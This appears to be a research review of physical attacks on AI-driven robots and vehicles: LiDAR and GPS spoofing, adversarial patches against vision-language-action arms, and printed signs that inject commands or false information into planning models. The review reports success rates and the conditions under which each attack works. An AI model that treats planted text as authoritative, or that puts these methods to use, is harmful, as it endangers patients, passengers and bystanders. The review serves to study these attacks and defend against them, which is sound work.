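A laser can also deliver recorded speech to a microphone silently. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) describes the laser attack as carrying a recording of the target speaker's voice. Recognising the voice is therefore not enough to show that the speaker is present.

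When Zhang and colleagues tested DolphinAttack in 2017, Siri accepted its wake phrase only from the phone's owner but then took commands from anyone, and Amazon's Echo didn't check who was speaking at all. A recording of the owner offers no advantage against a device that accepts any voice. Lu and colleagues used synthetic speech to give false commands to a robot arm that had no voice check, so their results don't show how a robot with speaker recognition would respond to a recording of its real user.

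LiDAR is open to replay too. If a pulse returns after a time t, the distance is

d = c·t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A copy of the pulse that arrives late makes an object seem farther away than it is. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment that delayed the signal from a real wall. The LiDAR reported the wall at the wrong distance, and the same study produced two "ghost" walls in different places.

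An attacker who simply replays a LiDAR's pulses can't send one back before it arrives, so the false object can't appear closer to the LiDAR than the attacker's equipment. A roadside device could make a false wall appear behind itself, but not directly in front of an approaching car.

The software that interprets a false reading also has to accept it as real. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers fed recordings of an earlier LiDAR attack to Baidu's Apollo, but its object detector found no obstacle. A real car reflects pulses over a wide angle and produces many points, whereas the recorded attack covered a narrow angle and produced far fewer.

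### LiDAR attacks at driving speed

More recent attacks on LiDAR send new pulses instead of replaying old ones, and can add fake objects or hide real ones. In 2024, Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* reported that researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University tested nine commercial LiDARs and found weaknesses in both older and newer models. Most experiments of this kind took place indoors or in car parks, with targets that stood still or moved at 5 km/h or less.

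The same group later tested the attacks at realistic speeds. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues put a device beside a private road and aimed it at the LiDAR on an approaching car, starting when the car was about 110 metres away. They measured how often detection software missed a pedestrian standing near the road.

| Test | Who drove | Top speed | Result |
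|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian | A person | 60 km/h | The software missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away |
| Hide an inflatable car | Self-driving software | 5 km/h | The vehicle hit the inflatable car |
| Add a ghost wall | Self-driving software | 15 km/h | The vehicle stopped and stayed stopped during the attack |

Twenty metres is roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h, before any allowance for reaction time. Without the attack, the software almost always detected the pedestrian at between 20 and 40 metres, so the attack clearly caused the difference. To hide an object, an attack must keep working for many frames in a row, while a ghost wall may need to appear in only a few to cause hard braking.

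The evidence is less clear for a newer type of LiDAR, which gives its pulses a pattern so that it can reject pulses from other devices. Sato and colleagues adapted their attack to it, and at 60 km/h the software missed the pedestrian every time at distances beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian 50% of the time under attack and 51% of the time without one, so the attack made no measurable difference at that range.

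No test combined high speed with self-driving software. In the 60 km/h test a person was driving, so the failure to detect the pedestrian didn't affect how the car drove. In the crash test the software was driving, but at little more than walking pace. Without the attack, it had stopped seven metres short of the inflatable car. Sato and colleagues think it very likely that the same crash could happen at high speed, but say their test site was too limited to try it.

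That inference is reasonable for a vehicle like theirs but harder to extend to a commercial robotaxi, which may check its LiDAR data against cameras and radar and may have unpublished defences. The roadside device also followed only one LiDAR at a time and needed a straight, flat road. Sato and colleagues reply that other sensors have weaknesses too and that an attacker could use several devices, but they didn't test an attack on a vehicle that combined different types of sensor.

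### False satellite positions

Satellite spoofing, which means giving a receiver false positioning signals, is the one sensor attack in this group with a long record outside the laboratory. A receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. For each satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = dᵢ + c·b

where dᵢ is the true distance, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's own clock. With four or more satellites, the receiver can work out both its position and b.

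An attacker can record satellite signals at one place and rebroadcast them at another. The rebroadcast delays every signal equally, and the receiver treats that delay as part of its clock error, so it calculates the position of the antenna that made the recording. If the hospital robot received such signals while crossing the yard, its map would show it where that antenna had been. A digital signature on the satellites' messages wouldn't reveal the attack, because the satellites did send them. Other spoofers generate counterfeit signals, which lets them choose the false position more freely. Jamming only drowns out the signals, leaving the receiver without a position.

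In September 2026, testers at Jammertest, an annual exercise in Norway, gave a helicopter's GPS a false track out to sea for 40 minutes, according to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026).

Ships provide the broadest evidence from normal operations. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) summarises Georgia Institute of Technology research on positions broadcast by more than 367,000 vessels. The researchers found 31 areas with persistent abnormal GPS activity, and strong evidence of large-scale spoofing in at least 22 of them. False positions stand out in this data because they can make a ship appear to move in physically impossible ways.

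The study detected spoofing in the Red Sea months before the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, lists the grounding among accidents that people have attributed to spoofing. The earlier spoofing makes that explanation plausible, but it doesn't establish what the ship's receiver showed that day or how the crew responded.

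EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) gives two large figures for aircraft that are hard to compare. The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, while a separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The monthly estimate is higher than the 21-month count, so they must measure different things. One spoofing transmitter can affect every aircraft that passes, and not every crew will file a report.

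Drones are closer to the robots discussed here because they have no pilot on board to notice a mistake. By December 2026, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times and six had come down in the country, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). One hit the chimney of a power plant. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that in May, after a Ukrainian drone struck an empty fuel depot in Latvia, a Ukrainian official said Russia was spoofing the drones and diverting them into the Baltic states.

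Spoofing would explain these flights, but Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, also listed human or technical errors in setting the routes as a possible cause. Either a routing error or spoofing could bring a drone down in the same place, and the wreckage may not show which was responsible.

These reports show that false positions occur outside the laboratory, and any robot that relies on satellite navigation could receive one. None of the reports describes a ship, aircraft or drone controlled by a language model or a VLA. A more capable model might notice that its camera view doesn't match the map, but it could also base more decisions on the error. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that predict the results of their actions before they move. It points out that false satellite, LiDAR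 or motion readings become the starting point for those predictions. If the robot also uses the predictions to check that a movement is safe, the check starts from the same false position and may approve a movement that is dangerous where the robot really is.

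## What can printed patterns and altered objects do?

An adversarial patch can mislead a robot even when its camera records the scene correctly. Researchers first built patches against image classifiers, which only name what a picture shows, as in Brown and colleagues' *Adversarial Patch* (2017). The next year, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign that made a classifier read it as a different sign.

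More recent patches have stopped VLA-controlled arms from completing most of their tasks, usually in simulators and sometimes in laboratories. Studies differ widely in how much the attacker must know and in how much of the disruption comes from the pattern itself.

### Why can a meaningless pattern mislead a model?

Training shapes a vision model's responses only to pictures like those it was trained on. Some unusual patterns of coloured pixels look like noise to a person but can produce much stronger responses inside the model than any ordinary object does.

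Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, define the attacker's goal, in slightly simplified form, as

p* = argmax_p E[ J(x, p, T) ]

Here x is a camera view, T is the position and angle at which the patch p appears in it, J measures the robot's error, and E is the average over many views and positions. The patch must stay within a size limit. The attacker wants the single pattern that causes the most error on average, because a pattern that worked in only one photograph would stop working as soon as the arm or the camera moved.

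A patch can look like a recognizable object or picture rather than noise. In the same study, patches made with an older method came to resemble the robot's own gripper. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, produced patches that look like ordinary pictures, so staff watching for strange patterns might not notice one.

*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) suggests why patches are especially damaging to robot arms. To choose a movement, many VLAs give each part of the picture a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. If a patch gets a weight of 0.8, only 0.2 is left for the gripper, the target object and everything else. The model may still recognise the target as a cup but lose the exact position it needs to grasp it.

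To test this, Yin and Zhang compared patches designed only to attract attention with patches designed only to distort the model's representation of the scene and its match with the instruction. The attention patches caused far more failures in OpenVLA. That supports their explanation but doesn't prove that the shift in attention caused the failures. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses attention in its attack but describes it as a proxy rather than a causal explanation.

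### How much of the damage comes from the pattern?

Any piece of paper on a table can distract a robot or hide something it needs to see. To measure the effect of the pattern itself, researchers therefore have to compare the optimised patch with a harmless one of the same size in the same place.

Yin and Zhang made this comparison in the LIBERO simulator. OpenVLA failed 23.2% of its tasks with no patch, 49.5% with a random patch and 100% with an optimised one. The share of the added failures that a random patch also produced is

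(49.5 − 23.2) / (100 − 23.2) = 26.3 / 76.8 ≈ 34%

About a third of the added failures therefore came from having any patch in view. A study that reported only the first and last figures would have attributed all the added failures to the attacker's pattern.

The same calculation works for other studies that included a harmless patch. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked VLAs and world action models, which choose movements and predict how the scene will change. The table shows the share of simulated tasks that each model failed, and includes one world action model, FastWAM.

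| Study and model | No patch | Harmless patch | Optimised patch | Share of added failures also seen with harmless patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Zhang, OpenVLA | 23.2% | 49.5% | 100% | 34% |
| Yin and Zhang, OpenVLA-OFT | 3.2% | 19.7% | 97.7% | 17% |
| Yin and Zhang, π0 | 14.5% | 19.2% | 62.6% | 10% |
| Han and colleagues, OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% | 26% |
| Liu and colleagues, FastWAM | 4.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% | 53% |
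| Liu and colleagues, π0 | 7.0% | 23.8% | 74.0% | 25% |

The pattern clearly matters in every row, but the share varies from a tenth to more than half. Part of the variation probably comes from the patch's position. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, a random patch placed clear of the task objects lowered OpenVLA's success rate only from 76.5% to 71.7%, whereas the FastWAM figures come from a patch under the object the robot had to pick up.

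A random patch covers part of the view, and its bright, busy pattern may also distract the model. None of these comparisons included a plain grey card, which would help to separate the two effects.

In the largest test on a real arm, Yin and Zhang ran 2,000 trials on five tasks, such as opening a drawer and stacking cubes, with 500 in each of four conditions. A printed patch cut the average success rate from 71.6% to 23.0%. The sample is large enough to show that the patch did serious harm, but the test did not include a random printed patch as a control, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the pattern.

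### How much does the attacker need to know?

In Yin and Zhang's tests, the attacker had white-box access to the robot's model. Someone who wants to attack a hospital's robot may not have that access, so other researchers have tried attacks that require less. The table compares four of these attempts. Its simulator results can't be used to rank the attacks, because the studies used different patches and positions.

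| Study | What the attacker has | Simulator result | Real-arm result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, universal patch, November 2025 | The inside of one model, but not the robot's | Success fell from 98% to 6% on a close relative, and from 92% to 86% on π0 | Every attacked run failed on three tasks, each repeated three times |
| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | The first frames of a run, plus information from inside the robot's model | OpenVLA failed 81% of tasks | Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another |
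| Han and colleagues, August 2026 | Only the movements that the robot's model predicts | OpenVLA failed 86% of tasks, and π0-FAST failed all of them | The arm froze during a demonstration on one task |
| Liu and colleagues, one patch for many models, November 2026 | The inside of one model, but not the robot's | Success fell to between 26% and 50% on four other models | Printed patches disrupted tasks |

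A universal patch is a single pattern meant to work across many scenes, and a transferable one also works on models the attacker never examined. *When Robots Obey the Patch* tested both properties with a patch computed from OpenVLA. The patch worked best on a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO task sets. On versions trained on one set each, it reduced the average success rate from 97% to 43.5%. These models all derive from OpenVLA. The success rate of π0, which has a different design and different training data, fell by only six percentage points.

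One explanation is that related models represent images in similar ways. The researchers found that a linear formula applied to one model's image features could account for about 65% of the variation in another's. A pattern that strongly shifts the first model's features should therefore shift the second's too. A hospital has some reason to worry, then, if its robot runs on a modified version of a public model.

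Liu and colleagues' *One Patch, Many Policies* seems to contradict the result for π0. Their patch, computed from FastWAM, cut π0's success rate from 93% to 26%. Placement may explain much of the difference. With the same patch at three other spots on the table, π0 succeeded in 50.5% to 82.5% of tasks. When the researchers adapted the method from *When Robots Obey the Patch* to FastWAM and put that patch under the task object, π0's success rate fell to 49%. Even a random patch there left it at about 76%, below the 86% under the earlier study's attack. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different patch sizes and set-ups, but it suggests that a weak result from a badly placed patch is poor evidence that a model is robust.

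The attacker could also partly choose which part of a task failed by choosing where to put the patch. When Liu and colleagues put it under the second of two objects to be moved, the robots failed almost every task, but in about 90% of the failed runs they had already moved the first object correctly. An attacker would need to know which object the robot will handle and be able to reach the object's location beforehand, which is much easier in a public lobby than in a locked pharmacy.

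Wang and colleagues assume the attacker sees only the opening frames of a run, whereas earlier patch attacks on VLAs used images from a complete run. The attacker still needs information from inside the model, including its attention, so this isn't black-box access. Their laboratory results are among the strongest for any printed patch, with 50 trials per task and condition, but they too lack a random-patch control.

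The timing also makes their scenario less realistic. Computing a patch took 47 to 53 seconds on a powerful data-centre chip, but the longest simulated task lasts at most 520 steps, or 26 seconds at 20 steps per second. An attacker who watched the start of such a task would not have a patch ready before the task ended, and would still have to print the patch and put it in place. The method makes more sense against a robot that repeats similar tasks.

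Han and colleagues come closest to modeling an outside attacker. In the black-box version of their method, DURA, the attacker submits pictures and instructions to the model and sees only the movements it predicts. By default, each patch takes about 200,000 queries. Someone with a private copy of the model could send them unnoticed, but a company running the model as an online service would have a good chance of spotting them.

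DURA's attacker wants the robot to make a particular movement, such as staying still, but the attack success rate counts every failed task, including those the robot would have failed anyway. The 86% for OpenVLA is therefore a task failure rate and doesn't show how often the robot's movements matched the attacker's choice. Han and colleagues measure this separately.

In *When Robots Obey the Patch* and DURA's main tests, the results labelled "physical" came from the LIBERO simulator. "Physical" here means that the researchers computed the patches with a model trained on recordings of real robots. Readers who mistake these for laboratory results would greatly overestimate the evidence from real arms.

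### What happens after the patch is gone?

Removing a patch may not be enough for a robot to recover, because the robot's mistakes change what it sees next and may have left its arm in a position unlike any in its model's training. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO. With the patch always in view, the model's success rate fell from 91% to 9% on the Long tasks and from 94% to 20% on the Goal tasks. Wu and colleagues then reran the tasks, removed the patch partway through, and saved the exact state of the simulator at that moment. They restored that state and let the same model continue with a clear view and the same number of steps left.

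They compared the patch with several harmless disturbances to rule out simpler explanations. One was a random patch of the same size in the same place. In two others, the researchers added errors directly to the arm's movements, each as large as the errors that the optimised patch had caused. The errors pointed in a new random direction each time in one test, and always in the same direction in the other. For each disturbance, they calculated

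adversarial excess = recovery rate after the harmless disturbance − recovery rate after the optimised patch

The table shows how often the model still completed the task when the disturbance ended five action chunks (two seconds) after the patch began to affect the model's movements.

| What disturbed the arm | Long tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
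| Equally large errors in changing directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Equally large errors in one direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Optimised patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

Compared with the errors in one direction, the excess on the Long tasks was 50.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). Neither the size of the errors nor their steady direction can explain a gap that large. The patch leads the arm into positions that are unusually hard to recover from, though Wu and colleagues couldn't identify why. The original OpenVLA showed a similar gap, recovering 3.0% of the time after the optimised patch and 42.4% after a random one.

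The failures were "hard to recover from" only in a limited sense, because no object left the workspace and every failed run ended when the robot ran out of steps. With more time, some of the robots might have finished. The experiments also used one type of patch, which software pasted onto the camera images, so the size of the effect on a real arm is unknown.

Han and colleagues tested a printed patch on a real arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when someone took the patch away, and stopped again when it returned. This result is compatible with the previous one, because an arm that freezes stays near a familiar position, whereas an arm that keeps making wrong movements does not. A patch that only stops a robot may therefore do less lasting damage than one that keeps it moving.

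Patch defences have to work quickly as well as accurately. Wu and colleagues trained a version of the model to cope with the patch and let it take over while the patch was still in view. On the Long tasks, it completed 47.4% of the runs when it took over after 0.4 seconds, but 20.5% when it took over after two seconds.

### Changing the object itself

An attacker can also alter an object that the robot has to handle, for example by covering the object's surface with a computed texture. Liu and colleagues point out in *One Patch, Many Policies* that such a texture looks physically consistent from different angles, but that the attacker has to fit it to the shape of one particular object. The same flat patch can be placed under different objects, such as a cup or a box.

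Other attacks change an object's shape. Wang and colleagues cite research on robotic grasping in which subtle changes to the shape, or to the pixels in the object's picture, made grasps less stable. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) mentions 3D-printed objects that mislead the perception systems of self-driving cars.

An altered shape can make an object physically harder to hold, which a printed pattern can't do. More accurate vision might not prevent a failed grasp if the robot can't predict well how the object will slip. But the attacker has to get the robot to handle the altered object. At the hospital, that could mean replacing a sample tray, while a patch could go on any wall or table the camera sees. Most of the research on altered shapes predates VLAs or concerns other kinds of system, so it is weaker evidence about VLAs than the patch experiments are.

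### Do patches work on robots that plan in words?

All the patch experiments above used models that turn pictures into movements. Burbano and colleagues, who developed the sign attack CHAI, argue that attacks on perception don't carry over to robots that write a plan in text before they move. They say patches work well for shifting direct outputs such as a steering angle, but limits on size, perspective and context make them impractical against a text planner.

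A plausible reason is that VLAs depend more on exact positions than planners do. If a patch shifts a model's estimate of a cup's position by three centimetres, a VLA may close its gripper on empty air, while a planner with the same error may still output the correct instruction, "pick up the cup". Yin and Zhang likewise describe the loss of exact positions, rather than a failure to recognise the object, as the main danger for robot arms.

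Burbano and colleagues make this case in their introduction to argue for a new type of attack, but it is too strong as a general rule. They themselves cite work by Qi and colleagues in which a single computed image made vision-language models comply with a wide range of harmful requests, so a pattern can change what such a model writes. It is much less certain that a printed pattern could do so reliably as a robot moves and its viewpoint changes, or that it could make the planner choose a particular step.

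Some systems, such as Gemini Robotics 1.5, combine a text planner with a VLA. If the hospital's robot worked this way, a patch beside the sample tray might make the arm miss the tray without changing the written plan.

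## Can a written sign command a robot?

A written sign can change a robot's decisions, in some tests more than 90% of the time. The rate depends heavily on the model, the wording and what the user has already asked for. This attack is called physical prompt injection, meaning prompt injection through readable text in the robot's surroundings. It suits robots that plan in words, because their models can usually read words too. These robots may be hard to mislead with printed patterns.

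Suppose a visitor tapes a note beside the lift telling the hospital robot to take its samples to another building. The camera records the note accurately and the model reads it correctly, but the model then wrongly treats the note as having the same authority as an instruction from the nurse.

A sign can also mislead a model without containing a command. In a typographic attack, text in a picture, such as a "blood samples" label on a lunchbox, changes how a model identifies an object. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies these attacks on household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. A robot that never obeyed signs could still act on false information written on them, so it matters which kind of sign an experiment used.

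### Signs for drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues designed the CHAI attack for robots whose model writes down a decision before the robot moves. The attacker can put up a poster or show text on a display, but cannot touch the robot or break into its software. The attacker has black-box access to the model and can test signs on it beforehand, and also knows the robot's task and the standing instructions its developers wrote for the model. This assumes a lot of knowledge, although Burbano and colleagues say that such instructions often leak or appear in product documentation.

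The researchers tried the signs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and on InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download. In one task, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In another, a drone searched for a police car. In the third, a car had to decide whether to brake, turn or continue. They then printed signs and photographed them with a small robotic vehicle's camera. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the right decision was to stop.

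The table shows how often the model made the decision the attacker wanted, without a sign and then with one. For the first three tasks, the results come from pictures the researchers had not used when designing the signs.

| Test | Pictures | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | Simulated | 0% → 71% | 22% → 52% |
| Finding a police car | Simulated | 0% → 91% | 15% → 67% |
| Driving | Real streets, with signs added by software | 2% → 82% | 33% → 51% |
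| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | Photographs of printed signs | 4% → 88% | 17% → 54% |
| Small vehicle, sign to one side | Photographs of printed signs | 4% → 93% | 17% → 42% |

GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL in every test. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading of text. In the driving task, InternVL made the decision the attacker wanted in a third of cases even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

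UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that the small car drove itself through a university building and that the signs overrode its navigation. The percentages, however, seem to come from the model's decisions about separate photographs, which the researchers took while varying the sign's position, the obstacle's position and the lighting. These results show that a printed sign can mislead the model through a real camera in a real corridor, but not how often the car would have crashed, because a moving car takes new pictures as it approaches and may stop after one of them.

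The researchers also tested the drone landing in a closed loop, where the robot's actions change what it senses next. In a flight simulator, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. When a sign on the debris-covered roof described it as safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs. Every run repeated the same flight towards the same two roofs, so the sign worked reliably in that situation, but the result is only weak evidence about other buildings or approaches.

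### Do the words matter more than the lettering?

Burbano and colleagues compared well-chosen words in plain colours with poorly chosen words in optimised colours. The well-chosen words did better in all six combinations of model and task. When GPT-4o was looking for the police car, the well-chosen words succeeded 87% of the time and the poorly chosen words never did.

Appearance still made a large difference in some cases. In the landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours misled GPT-4o 26% of the time, and optimising the colours raised this to 73%. The researchers don't know why. People can read both versions, so a guard who checks only what a sign tells the robot to do could underestimate the sign's effect.

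In one small-vehicle example, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. It gave the sign more weight than the collision risk.

CHAI is short for "command hijacking", but the signs in two of its tasks gave false information rather than commands. The landing sign described a dangerous roof as safe, and the tracking sign labelled an ordinary car as a police car. Only the driving signs gave commands. In the hospital example, false information could be a notice saying that the laboratory had moved. The robot would still be following the nurse's order, but it would go to the wrong place.

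The same study compared signs with patches, and the results give some support to its argument that patches work poorly against robots that plan in text. In the landing task, a computed patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. But the researchers tested the patches on LLaVA and the signs on two other models, so the comparison is rough.

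### Twenty notes and three baskets

CHAI used a search to find effective wording for its signs. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) instead wrote 20 short notes of different types and tested them all in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. A camera above a table photographed three coloured baskets, some plastic fruit and vegetables, and one printed note. The model had to choose an item and a basket, and the correct choice was always a fruit and the blue basket. No robot arm carried out the plans, so the attack success rate is the share of written plans that matched what the note was meant to achieve.

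| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label on the workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| Direct contradiction of the user | 29% | 35% | 7% |
| Claim to speak for the system, an operator or a safety procedure | 72% | 70% | 11% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

A harmless greeting on the same piece of paper had a success rate of 0% with all three models, which shows that the words of the attack, rather than the paper, caused the wrong plans. CHAI's small-vehicle test lacks this control, because the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs when they measured the rate without an attack.

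The study's 5,670 trials provide less evidence than 5,670 different combinations would, because they repeat 567 combinations of picture, command and model ten times each, on settings that make a model give nearly the same answer every time. The repeats measure each combination precisely, but they don't show how the models would respond to other notes or other tables.

The overall rates also understate what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker would use only the notes that work. One note that claimed an operator's authority succeeded in 80% of trials on average across the three models. Even if GPT-4o and Gemini obeyed it every time, Qwen must have obeyed it in at least about 40% of trials, far above its overall rate of 5%.

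More detailed commands didn't protect the models. Gemini followed the notes 21% of the time when the user simply asked for a fruit in the blue basket, and 41% of the time when the user spelled out the whole sorting rule. Notes that proposed a new rule never worked against the simpler commands, but when the user gave the full rule, they succeeded 38% of the time on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the attacker something to rewrite.

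The models were also vulnerable to different notes. When a note told the robot to pick up a different object, Gemini obeyed it every time under two of the three commands, while GPT-4o and Qwen never did. A test on one model is therefore a poor guide to which signs will work on another.

### Did the models notice the notes?

Each model had to give a brief reason for its plan. Samarakoon and colleagues searched these reasons for references to the note and found them in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. They conclude that the models read the notes and knowingly deferred to them.

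The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion well, but it doesn't establish "knowingly". The required answer format put the item and the basket before the reason, so the model may have written the reason to explain a choice it had already made. The reason shows that the model had read the note and could connect it to the plan, but not how it weighed the note against the user's command.

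When attacks failed, Gemini explicitly rejected the note in 29.6% of cases, Qwen in 20.2% and GPT-4o in 11.2%. In the rest, the model's reason didn't mention the note. Qwen ignored the note about four times as often as it rejected it, and Samarakoon and colleagues attribute the low success rate of attacks on Qwen mainly to inattention. If they are right, a larger or more prominent note might remove much of Qwen's protection.

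They go too far, however, in saying that Qwen always complied when it mentioned the note. Their own percentages imply about 90 successful attacks on Qwen and about 345 explicit rejections. The share of mentions that ended in compliance is then

90 / (90 + 345) ≈ 21%

The same calculation gives about 77% for GPT-4o and 58% for Gemini. Most of Qwen's resistance came from overlooking the notes, but it also seems to have rejected more of the notes it did mention. Both findings rely on a keyword search, which could miss an indirect reference or count a passing mention as a rejection.

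Chang and colleagues found that signs had similarly little effect on a wider group of seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models could read the text in a scene, but it often influenced fewer than 10% of their decisions. Ignoring signs protects a robot from misleading ones, but half of the task in these tests was to follow helpful ones, such as a notice that a microwave oven was out of use. Signs had more influence on the models with better spatial perception, but those models followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones.

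### Distance, angle and light

A sign has no effect if the robot can't read it. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, measured this in offices and outdoors with a camera-equipped ground vehicle and six models, including GPT-4o. The models chose navigation actions such as stopping or turning. The attacker never saw the user's request and couldn't query the system, but knew its name and used it to address the system on the signs.

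The table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates among the six models.

| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 81–99% |
| 3 metres away | 50–89% |
| 5 metres away | 5–36% |
| Facing the sign | 67–99% |
| 45° to one side | 53–82% |
| 60° to one side | 3–31% |
| Daytime | 61–100% |
| Night | 55–97% |
| Clear picture | 67–99% |
| Heavy blur from rough ground | 25–55% |

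Distance and viewing angle greatly affected the attack's success, but lighting made little difference. Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to changes in viewing angle, but their results support this only up to about 45°. At 60°, volunteers still rated the text moderately readable, yet no model followed it more than 31% of the time. Bystanders may therefore be able to read a sign at angles where the robot can't.

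Ling and colleagues point out that a robot driving towards a sign will usually get close enough to read it. But with the slowest planner in the MotorMind tests, a moving robot might take one picture when the sign is too far away to read and the next after it has passed the sign.

Experiments with smart glasses produced the same pattern at lower rates. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) printed misleading text, took more than 200 photographs of it with a pair of camera glasses, and showed them to 12 models. The most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, followed the text 67% of the time at one metre and 29% at two and a half metres. GPT-4o's rate fell from 26% to zero over the same distance. Dim light and a 45° angle had smaller effects than distance. Glasses that describe stairs as flat ground to a blind person could cause the same kind of accident as a misled robot, though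 the study did not test robots.

People nearby may not notice the attack. Some of the texts used against glasses were in a language that the wearer might not understand, and some were in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. Burbano and colleagues likewise found that their driving signs worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Ling and colleagues found that the effect of translation varied widely between models. The success rate against GPT-4o fell from 95% in English to 87% or 88% in three other languages, while the rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 98% to 24% or less.

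### When the sign is the only instruction

In most of these tests, the user had already given the robot a task. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the user hasn't. It defines an indirect environmental jailbreak as text in the robot's surroundings that leads its model to plan something its safety training should prevent, such as injuring a living thing or destroying property.

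In one study, researchers used software to paste 3,957 harmful instructions into pictures of 544 scenes from a home simulator. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each model's plan was harmful. The attack success rate was 75% for Qwen3-VL-Plus, 59% for GPT-4o, 56% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 32% for DeepSeek-VL2, 30% for GLM-4.5 and 21% for Claude 3.5. The rate hardly changed whether the text was on the floor, a table or a wall. The study didn't test real robots, and a robot can't always carry out a harmful plan.

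Qwen models were therefore the most resistant in the basket test and the most vulnerable in this one. The versions differ, which may explain some of the gap. The lack of a competing order probably explains more, since a model that pays little attention to signs while following a user may have nothing else to follow when no user gives an order. The method also favoured attacks on Qwen, because the researchers refined their texts using other Qwen models.

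Harmful instructions can get past a model's safety training more easily or less easily when they are written in a scene or image instead of typed, so developers would have to test each model both ways. In one comparison, 29% of unmodified harmful instructions succeeded when typed to the model, and 57% succeeded when placed in the scene. *Reading Between the Pixels*, a study of 1,000 harmful prompts with no robot involved, found the opposite for two other models. GPT-4o complied with 36% of typed prompts and 8% of those in images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 47% and 22%. A small Qwen3-VL model did about as badly with both.

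In a second test, Li and colleagues used signs to make robots give up harmless jobs. GPT-4o's rate of successful plans fell from 53% to 13%, and Qwen3-VL's from 60% to 14%. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a hospital's deliveries doesn't need the robot to do anything dangerous, so this result may matter more in hospitals than the harmful plans do.

### Why do the rates differ so much?

GPT-4o took part in all but one of these experiments, and its results range from 0% to 95%.

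| Study | What the user wanted | What counted as success | GPT-4o's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | A safe roof, a police car or the right driving action | The decision matched the attacker's choice | 71–93% |
| Ling and colleagues, real vehicle | Directions to a destination | The attacker's word appeared in the output | 95% |
| Li and colleagues, simulated homes | Nothing | Another model judged the plan harmful | 59% |
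| Samarakoon and colleagues | A fruit in the blue basket | The item and basket matched the attacker's choice | 27% |
| Li and colleagues, smart glasses | An answer about the scene | Another model judged the answer misled | 0–62%, depending on the task |

Much of the variation probably comes from how much the user's command left open. Someone who asks for a safe roof hasn't said which one, so a sign that labels a roof safe supplies the missing detail. In the basket test, the user had already named the blue basket or given a rule that led to it, so a note had to override the command. This would explain why plain descriptions worked in CHAI, while ordinary labels failed in every trial of the basket test. If so, the hospital robot is more vulnerable when a nurse asks it to find an empty storeroom than when the nurse gives a room number.

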